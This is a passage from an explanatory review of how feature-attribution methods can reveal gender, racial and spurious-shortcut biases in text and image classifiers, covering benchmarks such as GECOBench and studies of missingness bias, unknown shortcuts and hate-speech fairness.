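| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT tended to have stronger position preferences and ModernBERT stronger token preferences, but the method mattered at least as much as the model. On full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position score of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for integrated gradients. The preferences also varied between copies of the same model more than chance would explain.

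Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods, because the models had nothing to learn. But the output of a model trained on random labels may still depend more on some positions than on others, so the preferences may come from the models. Two standard faithfulness tests gave results close to zero, but they measure changes in the probability of the correct label. With random labels, changes in opposite directions would tend to cancel, so these results do not show whether the models ignored the highlighted tokens. Whether the preferences come from the methods or the models, they do not reflect anything useful for the task.

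A second experiment used models that had learned to decide whether a text expressed cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and the dataset included every possible order, so an attribution method without a position preference would find its top-scoring word in each position a third of the time. With BERT, the top word was in the last sentence somewhat more often, especially in texts with no cause and effect. In those texts, the methods also chose more punctuation and function words such as "the", apparently because there was no causal word to highlight.

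On GECO, such preferences could raise or lower mass accuracy. As a rough model, suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of the attribution reflects fixed preferences and the rest reflects what the classifier relies on. Then

$$\mathrm{MA} = (1-\lambda)R + \lambda Q$$

where $R$ is the share of the classifier's reliance that falls on marked words and $Q$ is the share of the preferences that does. Take a classifier that uses only the pronouns, so that $R = 1$. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the preference is for the full stop, its mass accuracy is 0.70. A second classifier relies on stereotyped words for a fifth of its decision, so $R = 0.8$. If the preference is for the first word and that word is "She", its mass accuracy is $0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86$. The classifier with the stereotype gets the higher score.

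Applying the same attribution method to both classifiers doesn't rule this out, because the preferences Kamp and colleagues found depend on the model as well as the method. GECOBench averages over five training runs, which reduces the effect of random starting weights but not any systematic effect of the training scheme. For instance, retraining BERT's embeddings replaces the vectors for both the full stop and "kitchen". If attribution to the full stop then falls, mass accuracy rises without any change in how the classifier treats women and men.

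The size of this effect on GECO is unknown. The top-scoring token does not show what share of the total attribution a preference takes up, and a clear clue like "She" may outweigh the preference. Researchers could get a first estimate by training each version of BERT on GECO with shuffled labels and measuring how much attribution goes to the first word, the punctuation and the marked words.

### Errors from masking words

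LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion introduce a different error when they replace words or pixels with a placeholder, because a classifier may react to the placeholder itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible.

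They measure this distortion, called missingness bias, by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without masking:

$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of masked inputs that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of intact inputs that it assigns to $c$. If masking does not change the shares, $D$ is zero. If a classifier divides intact texts evenly between two classes but puts 78% of masked texts in one of them, $D$ would be about 0.17.

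For text, Sridhar and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and had an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer them. After they fine-tuned the model on masked questions, the distortion was still 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on another.

This could lower mass accuracy even for a classifier with no stereotype. Suppose a classifier uses only the word "She" in "She touches the heart of her Aunt", and losing that word lowers the probability of "female" by 0.30. Suppose also that each placeholder lowers the probability by another 0.02, whatever word it replaces. Occlusion then gives "She" a score of 0.32 and each of the other six words 0.02. With "She" and "her" marked, mass accuracy is 0.34/0.44, or 0.77. Without the placeholder effect, it would be 1. In a longer sentence, with more stray scores, it would be lower than 0.77.

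The placeholder effect has the opposite sign for a class that masking favours. GECOBench discards the signs, so these stray scores would also lower mass accuracy. LIME should have a similar problem, because a fixed effect per placeholder adds the same amount to every word's weight in its linear model.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the distortion by adding a small linear layer to the classifier's output. They train the layer so that its output for a masked input matches the classifier's original output for the intact input. This cut the distortion from 0.10 to 0.00002 on a tabular breast cancer dataset. On brain scans, it improved LIME and SHAP explanations, as measured by a standard faithfulness test. The classifier stays the same, but the attributions now describe the classifier together with the added layer. An auditor would therefore have to check that the layer does not hide or create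 bias.

The placeholder effect may also differ between GECOBench's training schemes. BERT's pre-training included many sentences with a mask token, so its frozen layers were trained on inputs with missing words. GECO's sentences contain no mask token, so when the embeddings are retrained from random values, the mask token's vector stays close to its starting values. If an attribution method uses this token as its placeholder, attributions for the retrained classifier could differ from those for a frozen one, even if both classifiers processed every real word in the same way.

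## Searching for a bias that nobody has named

To calculate attribution correctness, someone has to specify the right features in advance. GECO makes this fairly easy, because its classes differ only in words that the annotators changed. But an auditor who receives a classifier for X-rays or job applications usually has no balanced dataset, no marked words or pixels, and no particular shortcut in mind. They have to look at the explanations and notice that something is wrong.

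In 2022, the most direct test of whether explanations can reveal an unknown bias had discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network and does not know that it detects knee arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray. They conclude that explanations can confirm that a network relies on a visible shortcut if the engineer already suspects it, but are unreliable for finding one that nobody suspects.

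### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network then assigned to the affected class. They counted a network as having the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched. In normal networks, less than 10% switched for every signal and class.

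They tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heat maps. TCAV scored concepts that the user defines with example images, such as the wrist or the tag. Influence functions ranked the training images by how much each affected the network's error on a given test image.

For heat maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows how closely the heat maps for images containing the signal matched an ideal map of the signal alone.

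| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag | Hands: network uses blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, much as in the later watermark re-test. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal networks. None of the methods found the blur, perhaps partly because blurring removes edges, which attribution methods often highlight.

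Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor whose images do not contain the signal. They compared the heat maps of networks with and without the shortcut on ordinary images. If the maps are very similar, the auditor gets no warning. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so by their own rule of thumb, most of the maps looked different. But two normal networks with different random seeds might also produce dissimilar maps, and an auditor with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

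When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both without false alarms in the normal networks, but it did poorly on the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between networks with and without the shortcut, so they would not alert an auditor who hadn't thought to test for a tag. Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when a network used the tag, but this helps only if the auditor happens to choose a tagged test image.

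### How people used the explanations

In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. The median ratings were as follows.

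| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the classifier with the shortcut. The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which seems to slightly understate the effect of heat maps. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut classifier 3 and the normal one 4, while those without explanations rated both 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, though not enough to reject the shortcut classifier.

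A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), is more positive and calls heat maps a valuable aid in detecting bias. It also warns that they can cause confirmation bias, because experts who find one apparent problem from a few examples may stop looking for others.

### Traces that people cannot see

Within the year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, while a perfect explanation scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how the maps are made.

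Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier, the detector, to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained had a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. With heat maps from integrated gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on both.

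The detector was at least 98% accurate on the second dataset even for images that did not contain the signal and belonged to unaffected classes. A person would see nothing suspicious in these heat maps. The accuracy is surprisingly high, because in the toy example both networks should classify such images by shape, so even ideal heat maps should be the same for both. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network processes unrelated classes. The two groups of networks also learned from different images, and the detector may have picked up some other effect of that difference.

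The heat maps therefore contain more information than people can use, but an auditor can't easily extract it because the detector learned from networks with a known shortcut. An auditor who could build such networks would already know what to look for.

### When the clue is missing from the image

Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a heat map may look reasonable simply because the image does not contain the shortcut. SpRAy, which revealed the aeroplane padding, reduces this problem by clustering many heat maps. In their example of handwritten digits, half of the zeros are red and all the remaining digits are white. SpRAy separates the zeros that the network recognises by colour from those it recognises by shape. Nobody has to suggest colour beforehand, although someone still has to interpret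 the clusters. In their tests on datasets with very few counterexamples to the shortcut, SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

Clustering does not help if none of the test images contain the clue. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to the test photographs. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. When they applied GradCAM to one of these mistakes, it mainly highlighted the sheep.

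A simple calculation shows how an attribution method can miss the cause. Suppose the network's score for "sheep" is

$$F = 2s + 5p$$

where $s$ is 1 if the animal looks like a sheep and $p$ is 1 if the red square is present. For a sheep without the square, input-times-gradient gives the animal a score of 2 and the square a score of $0 \times 5 = 0$. Yet the missing square is the reason that $F$ is too low. The plain gradient would give the square a score of 5, but in a real network the square consists of many pixels, and the gradient in an empty corner need not show how the network would respond to all of them together.

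Bacha and George therefore look for the clue in the training images. They first measure how strongly each training image is connected to the mistake, using

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

where $L$ is the network's error on an image and $\theta$ stands for its weights. If $S$ is positive, a small training step on the training image should also reduce the error on the test image. If it is negative, the step should make that error worse. They then calculate how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heat map of that image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heat map they show highlights the square.

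They also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images. In each training image, they kept the 20% of pixels with the highest scores, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.08. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

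In another experiment, they varied the proportion of dog photographs in a training set that had a coloured patch, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the network relied more on the patch, and a larger share of the top-scoring training pixels fell inside it. GECOBench lacks this kind of calibration. However, the researchers examined test photographs of ships to which they had added the same patch, so they relied on already knowing the clue. The evidence that the method can find a clue missing from the test image comes mainly from the sheep example.

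An auditor needs the training data, a mistake to start from, and enough knowledge of the task to see that a red square is irrelevant. The auditor can then suspect that the network relies on the square, and check by adding one to a photograph of a cow. Residual bias is harder to trace, because if BERT learned to associate "kitchen" with women in pre-training, searching GECO's training sentences would not find the source.

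### Concepts that would correct a network's mistakes

A method from May 2026 needs neither the original training data nor any labels for the bias. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues start with a finished image classifier and a separate set of images with ordinary class labels. They cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and collect the activations of one of its last layers in a matrix $A$. They then approximate this matrix as

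$$A \approx UW^\top$$

where no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. Each column of $W$ is a concept, such as leaves or feathers, and $U$ records how strongly it appears in each patch.

To find the suspicious concepts, they look at the classifier's mistakes. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. A classifier that relies on the background will tend to miss land birds over water and to mistake water birds on land for land birds. For each mistake, the researchers shift the activations $a$ in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

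$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the size of the shift. If the classifier relies on leaves to recognise land birds, the shift should add the leaf concept to the land birds it missed and remove the concept from the water birds it mistook for land birds. A concept's score is the average of these two rates. For example, if the shift adds leaves in 70% of the first group and removes them in 60% of the second, with no changes the other way, leaves score 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a suspected bias.

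They then removed the suspected concepts from the activations, without retraining the classifier. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where it did worst, such as water birds on land.

| Dataset | Original (%) | Suspected concepts removed (%) | Random concepts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
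| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA (blond or not, with gender as the shortcut) | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier relied on the suspected concepts and that doing so was harmful. The CelebA result is less certain because the random control varied so much. The CelebA concepts also corresponded only weakly to gender. One seemed to represent the length and shape of hair, and others the lips or eyes. An auditor can therefore use the method to find something that influences the classifier and still be unable to name it clearly.

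On coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, removing the suspected concepts lowered accuracy on the worst group from 31% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the images used for the audit. The method also raised false alarms: at the threshold of 0.55, it flagged one or two concepts on average in classifiers without a colour bias, compared with about three to six in the biased ones. The researchers chose that threshold using datasets whose bias they knew.

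The method also needs images that contain the shortcut, and it needs enough mistakes to analyse. On GECO's all-words data, the trained versions of BERT misclassify only about 2 to 13 of the 966 test sentences, so a text version of the method would have very few mistakes to analyse. A stereotype that changes the classifier's confidence but not its answers would cause none.

Researchers are still searching for unnamed shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) also looks for them in a network's internal representations, then retrains the network to ignore them. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) still cites the 2022 finding as an unsolved problem. Its own method, which is for image search, checks which features are unusually common among the top results. This reveals associations in a model's output but doesn't test what causes them.

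### From correlation to reliance in text

For text classifiers, the closest equivalent is *UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts, each written as a rule that a computer can check. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Because these correlations don't show that the classifier relies on the patterns, a language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's confidence falls.

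They applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, on six. Neither relied on a pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold.

On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test. They expected this, because the task is about words of praise and criticism. But a rewrite that keeps the meaning will probably replace one word of praise with another, so the result shows only that the classifier did not depend on the particular words.

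The auditor has less to do with this method than with the others, because it proposes and tests shortcuts automatically. However, it needs labelled data and can find only shortcuts that a simple rule can describe, which excludes differences in topic or style. A rewrite may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

For residual bias, the larger problem is that *UNMASK* runs its statistical tests before checking whether the classifier uses a pattern. On a dataset of toxic comments, the patterns included words for six of the eight social groups labelled in the data, but not for "male" or "female". Gender words may have been too weakly associated with toxicity to pass the tests, but a classifier could still have learned a stronger association in pre-training. On GECO, *UNMASK* would discard "kitchen" at this stage because the word is equally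 common in every class. An auditor looking for residual bias would have to skip the statistical tests and try the rewrites on every proposed pattern.

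## Hate-speech classifiers: attributions checked against a separate measure of bias

Wilming and colleagues warn that in toxic language detection, attributions may highlight gender words because of bias rather than meaning. The obvious words to check in such a classifier are those for social groups, and an auditor can measure bias without attributions by swapping one group for another. Wang and colleagues did this for a range of classifiers and checked whether the attributions matched the measured bias. Their study appeared in September 2025, and they revised it in February 2026.

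They found that attributions can identify a single classifier's unfair predictions but are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. This result is directly relevant to GECOBench, which compares classifiers trained under different schemes.

### When the identity word is the suspect

Attribution to "She" counts as correct on GECO, but in a hate-speech classifier it would be a reason for suspicion.

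This is only grounds for suspecting bias, though. Wang and colleagues define hate speech as abusive language that attacks an identifiable social group, so a classifier may need to notice that a comment is about a group, even though it should not matter which one. They left out comments with slurs or insulting names for a group, since such words are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

Take the invented comment "My Muslim neighbours ruined the street party again", and suppose that a classifier gives it a 0.62 probability of being toxic. If a placeholder replaces "Muslim", the probability falls to 0.47. Occlusion therefore gives the word a score of 0.15, and this is the comment's sensitive token reliance. If a comment contains several words from the list of group terms, the one with the largest absolute score counts:

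$$\mathrm{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S} |a_j|$$

Here $S$ is the set of group terms in the comment and $a_j$ is the attribution to word $j$. If the comment also contained "Islam", with a score of −0.20, the comment's reliance would be −0.20.

Individual unfairness, which comes from swapping the groups, uses no attributions. If $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class and $g$ is the group in the original comment, the formula is:

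$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Suppose the classifier scores the comment 0.46 when it contains "Christian" and 0.54 when it contains "Jewish". The average is 0.50, so individual unfairness is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The measure can miss unfairness when there are more than two groups, because it averages probabilities before comparing them. If the probabilities were 0.72 for "Christian" and 0.52 for "Jewish", their average would be 0.62 and the measured unfairness would be zero, even though the classifier treats the three groups differently. This can't happen for race and gender in the study, because each has only two groups.

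### The classifiers and the attribution methods

The comments come from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Wang and colleagues examined race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish), and sampled equal numbers of test comments for each group. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 8,000 comments each for race and gender and 6,300 for religion. They also prompted two small generative models, Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Qwen3 (four billion), to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic.

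Each model had several variants meant to be less biased. BERT and RoBERTa had six, including one trained with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the comments with the groups swapped. The generative models' variants were different prompts, such as an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

The revised study uses 16 variants of attribution methods. Three use attention weights, either directly or combined across layers. Eight come from four gradient-based methods (plain gradient, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift), each in a mean and an L2 version. Two are versions of occlusion, one with the signs of its scores and one without. The other three are Kernel SHAP; DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers of BERT or RoBERTa; and Progressive Inference, which uses a generative model's predictions partway through a text.

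### Finding unfair predictions within one classifier

To test detection, Wang and colleagues correlated reliance with individual unfairness across a single classifier's predictions. They did this separately for each combination of social group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table below shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. The last column is a standard faithfulness score, which is higher when masking the top-scoring words lowers the classifier's confidence more.

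| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3 | Faithfulness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signs dropped | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
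| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

Occlusion and most of the L2 methods also did well for other kinds of bias, on the other models and on Jigsaw. The mean versions were much weaker, which Wang and colleagues explain by the difficulty of getting the direction of each word's contribution right. Positive and negative components can cancel in GECOBench's sums too.

Occlusion has somewhat of a built-in advantage because it resembles the way individual unfairness is measured. Occlusion replaces the group term with a placeholder, and the unfairness measure replaces it with another group term. The L2 gradient doesn't replace any words, so its success is more informative.

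On Qwen3, the scores were useful for sorting predictions despite a modest correlation of 0.32. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of the model's race predictions by the L2 gradient of the group term and flagged the top half. The flagged predictions had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. The flagged half therefore contained about 98% of the total unfairness, although an auditor would still have to review 2,000 comments.

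I am less sure that the scores show why those predictions were unfair. Suppose that changing the group always lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by 0.5. A prediction of 0.60 then falls to 0.48, a drop of 12 points, while a prediction of 0.99 falls to 0.984, a drop of 0.6 points. The gradient of the probability is also smaller for the second prediction, because it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.01 at 0.99. If the attributions explain the probability, a low score may only mean that the classifier was certain. Comparing the scores with a ranking by uncertainty alone would show how much the group term adds.

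This might also explain why raw scores worked better than normalised ones, a result Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote. Dividing by the sentence's total removes the overall size of the scores, and that size may separate uncertain predictions from certain ones. Mass accuracy is normalised in the same way.

The detection results held up when the researchers changed several details. For gender, a list of only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") worked about as well as the full list of 222 words per gender. Results were similar for sentiment analysis of 1,000 tweets about women or men, and for language models without the usual training in human values.

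Asking a language model to judge its own predictions was much less effective. Qwen3 flagged 86 of the 4,000 predictions as influenced by stereotypes, but these were fairer on average than the rest (0.065 points of unfairness against 2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points against 2.35 for the rest. Both are open models from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

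### Faithfulness scores and human auditors

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between an attribution method's faithfulness and its ability to find unfair predictions. DecompX, for example, had the highest faithfulness score on BERT but a middling correlation with unfairness. They conclude that auditors should not choose a method by its faithfulness results.

The two versions of occlusion suggest a narrower conclusion, that the faithfulness test rewards getting the direction of a word's effect right, while detecting unfairness seems to depend mostly on the effect's size. The scores they give each word differ only in sign, yet one version has a faithfulness score of 13.16 and the other 0.79. The test masks the highest-scoring words and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. When the signs are removed, those words include some that counted against the prediction, and masking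 them raises confidence.

Wang and colleagues give two other reasons for the mismatch. Faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, but reliance concerns only the group terms. The tests also mask words instead of swapping groups. Suppose a classifier scores the comment about the neighbours 0.62 whichever religion it names and 0.47 when the placeholder replaces the religion. Faithful attributions would highlight "Muslim", but individual unfairness would be zero.

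The researchers also tested whether the attributions help people recognize biased predictions. Given an explanation for each prediction, six annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much it seemed to rely on racial bias, using 48 comments that BERT or Qwen3 had classified correctly. The correlation between these ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion. It was only 0.12 for input-times-gradient with the L2 norm, although that method had done well in the automatic test and annotators found it the easiest to interpret.

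With so few comments, the order of the top methods could easily be due to chance. The annotators never rated bias without an explanation, so some of the agreement may come from the comments themselves. They also knew to look for racial bias, which made their task easier than that of the participants who rated dog-breed classifiers without being warned about bias.

### Choosing the fairest classifier

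For the next test, Wang and colleagues compared the original and less biased variants of each model, seven each for BERT and RoBERTa and four each for the generative models. They averaged each variant's absolute reliance over a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, ranked the variants by this average, and compared the ranking with the one by individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they ranked the variants by individual unfairness on the validation comments.

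None of the attribution methods consistently matched the baseline at ranking the variants or identifying the fairest one. For the generative models, the baseline ranked all four variants correctly. Some methods did well in particular cases, such as the L2 gradient for race and religion on BERT, but an auditor could not know beforehand which method to trust.

The baseline used the same measure as the test, so one would expect it to be hard to beat. That is also a practical reason to use it. For race, it takes one extra run of the classifier per comment, whereas occlusion takes one for every word. On Qwen3, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment, and integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds and about 100 gigabytes of memory.

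The fairest variant also depends on the measure. These are some of the results for BERT and race on Civil Comments, where each gap is the difference between comments about Black people and comments about white people.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Individual unfairness (points) | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in false positives (points) | Gap in false negatives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
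| Standard | 78.4 | 3.17 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 |
| Groups swapped in extra copies | 76.8 | 0.50 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8 | 3.83 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 |

Training on swapped copies made individual predictions much less sensitive to the group but nearly doubled the gap in false negatives (toxic comments the classifier misses). No attribution-based score predicted these group gaps better than chance, and neither did measuring the gaps directly on the validation set.

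### Why good detection does not carry over to comparisons

Scores can track unfairness within every classifier and still rank the classifiers wrongly, as an invented example shows.

| | Reliance on three comments | Unfairness on the same comments (points) | Average reliance | Average unfairness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Classifier B | 10, 20, 30 | 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 2 |

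Within each classifier, reliance and unfairness are perfectly correlated. But B's average reliance is ten times A's, and B is only half as unfair. The scores are on a different scale in each classifier, and one scale cannot be converted to the other using the attributions alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change how a model behaves and therefore its attributions, which makes comparisons between variants less reliable. Training on swapped copies could have this effect. It teaches a classifier to treat the groups alike, but not necessarily to ignore that a comment names a group, so the classifier's reliance on group mentions could stay high while unfairness falls.

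A similar problem could affect GECOBench, because its training schemes could easily change the size and location of the attributions. The only direct check on its ranking, the 2024 prediction difference, gave mixed results.

Still, the hate-speech results do not refute GECOBench, for several reasons.

- Mass accuracy is a share of the total, so a change of scale that affects every word equally cancels out. Average reliance uses raw scores and has no such protection. A change that affects pronouns more than other words would still distort both.
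- Reliance covers only words on a list, whereas mass accuracy can respond to a stereotype about "kitchen" that nobody thought to list.
- The bias in question is different. GECOBench looks for associations left over from pre-training, while a hate-speech classifier may learn to treat groups unequally from the comments used for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not try to separate the two sources.
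- They tested a few ways of turning attributions into a score for a whole model, and they acknowledge that others might work.

Researchers could use GECO in the way that succeeded here. Within one version of BERT, they could check whether replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word changes the classifier's confidence most in the sentences with the least correct attributions.

*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) is an earlier comparison between classifiers that used a measure closer to attribution correctness. The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to identify five medical occupations from biographies, and to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. They used up to five methods meant to improve fairness. For each version trained on biographies, they measured how many of the words that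 people had marked as relevant were among the top-scoring words under LRP. For the court cases, they scored paragraphs against automatically extracted labels.

Fairer classifiers did not have more correct attributions. On the biographies, the ordinary classifier matched the human marks best, at 52.0%, and had a gap of 2.0 points between its scores for men and women. The version with the smallest gap, 1.0 points, matched 49.4%. Using the published figures for versions with LRP explanations, I get a rank correlation between fairness and correctness of about 0.3 on the biographies and −0.6 on the court cases. Neither is distinguishable from zero, with only six classifiers for the biographies and five for the court cases, and people had marked only 100 of the biographies. These results give no sign that one property could be used to measure the other, though Brandl and colleagues' description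 of the two as orthogonal is a little strong for such small samples.

They also predicted each person's gender from the classifiers' internal representations, with 93.2% accuracy for the ordinary classifier and 65.4% for a version trained with neutral pronouns, titles and names. Yet the neutral version had the largest gap between men and women, 4.2 points. A classifier can evidently lose much of what it encoded about gender without becoming fairer in its results. Even a perfect test for residual gender information would therefore not show which classifier treats people more equally.

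Attributions showed bias more clearly when it was extreme. Brandl and colleagues made a training set in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary classifier trained on this set failed to recognise any male nurses. Its attributions gave "she" and "Mrs" high positive scores for female nurses and gave "he" a negative score for male ones. The attributions agreed with a failure already obvious from the classifier's results.

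In hate-speech detection, correctness can also differ between groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their label. They measured how well attributions matched these words for posts about each of eight groups, and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. They report that removing bias from the predictions alone does not close this gap. Training the classifier to predict the marked words while also making the targeted group harder to recover from its representations did narrow it. Because that training directly rewards agreement with the annotators, a better match is not evidence of fairer predictions.

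### Penalising reliance during training

If attributions can locate unfair predictions, a developer might use them to make a classifier fairer. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for reliance on group terms to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the group terms in a comment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried several strengths and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on a validation set. A penalty tuned only for accuracy may be too weak to help, or may change the attributions without making the predictions fairer.

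The penalties often reduced the gap in false negatives substantially for all three kinds of bias, and reduced individual unfairness for race, usually with little loss of accuracy. The attention-based methods and input-times-gradient with the L2 norm gave the most reliable results. Not every measure improved. With a penalty based on integrated gradients, BERT's gap in false negatives for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points and its individual unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0, but its gap in accuracy rose from 1.6 to 3.3.

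This is better evidence than a correlation that attributions reflect what a classifier relies on, because the researchers changed the attributions and the unfairness often changed too. But a strong penalty may also make the classifier less responsive to words in general, which would lower unfairness without any effect specific to group terms.

Combining a penalty with an older method reduced individual unfairness further. For race, individual unfairness was 0.55 points after training on swapped copies of the comments, 1.47 with a penalty on input-times-gradient, and 0.001 with both. The combined figure may be misleading, because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have no individual unfairness, and the results for these combinations do not include accuracy.

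### Auditing a classifier trained to look less biased

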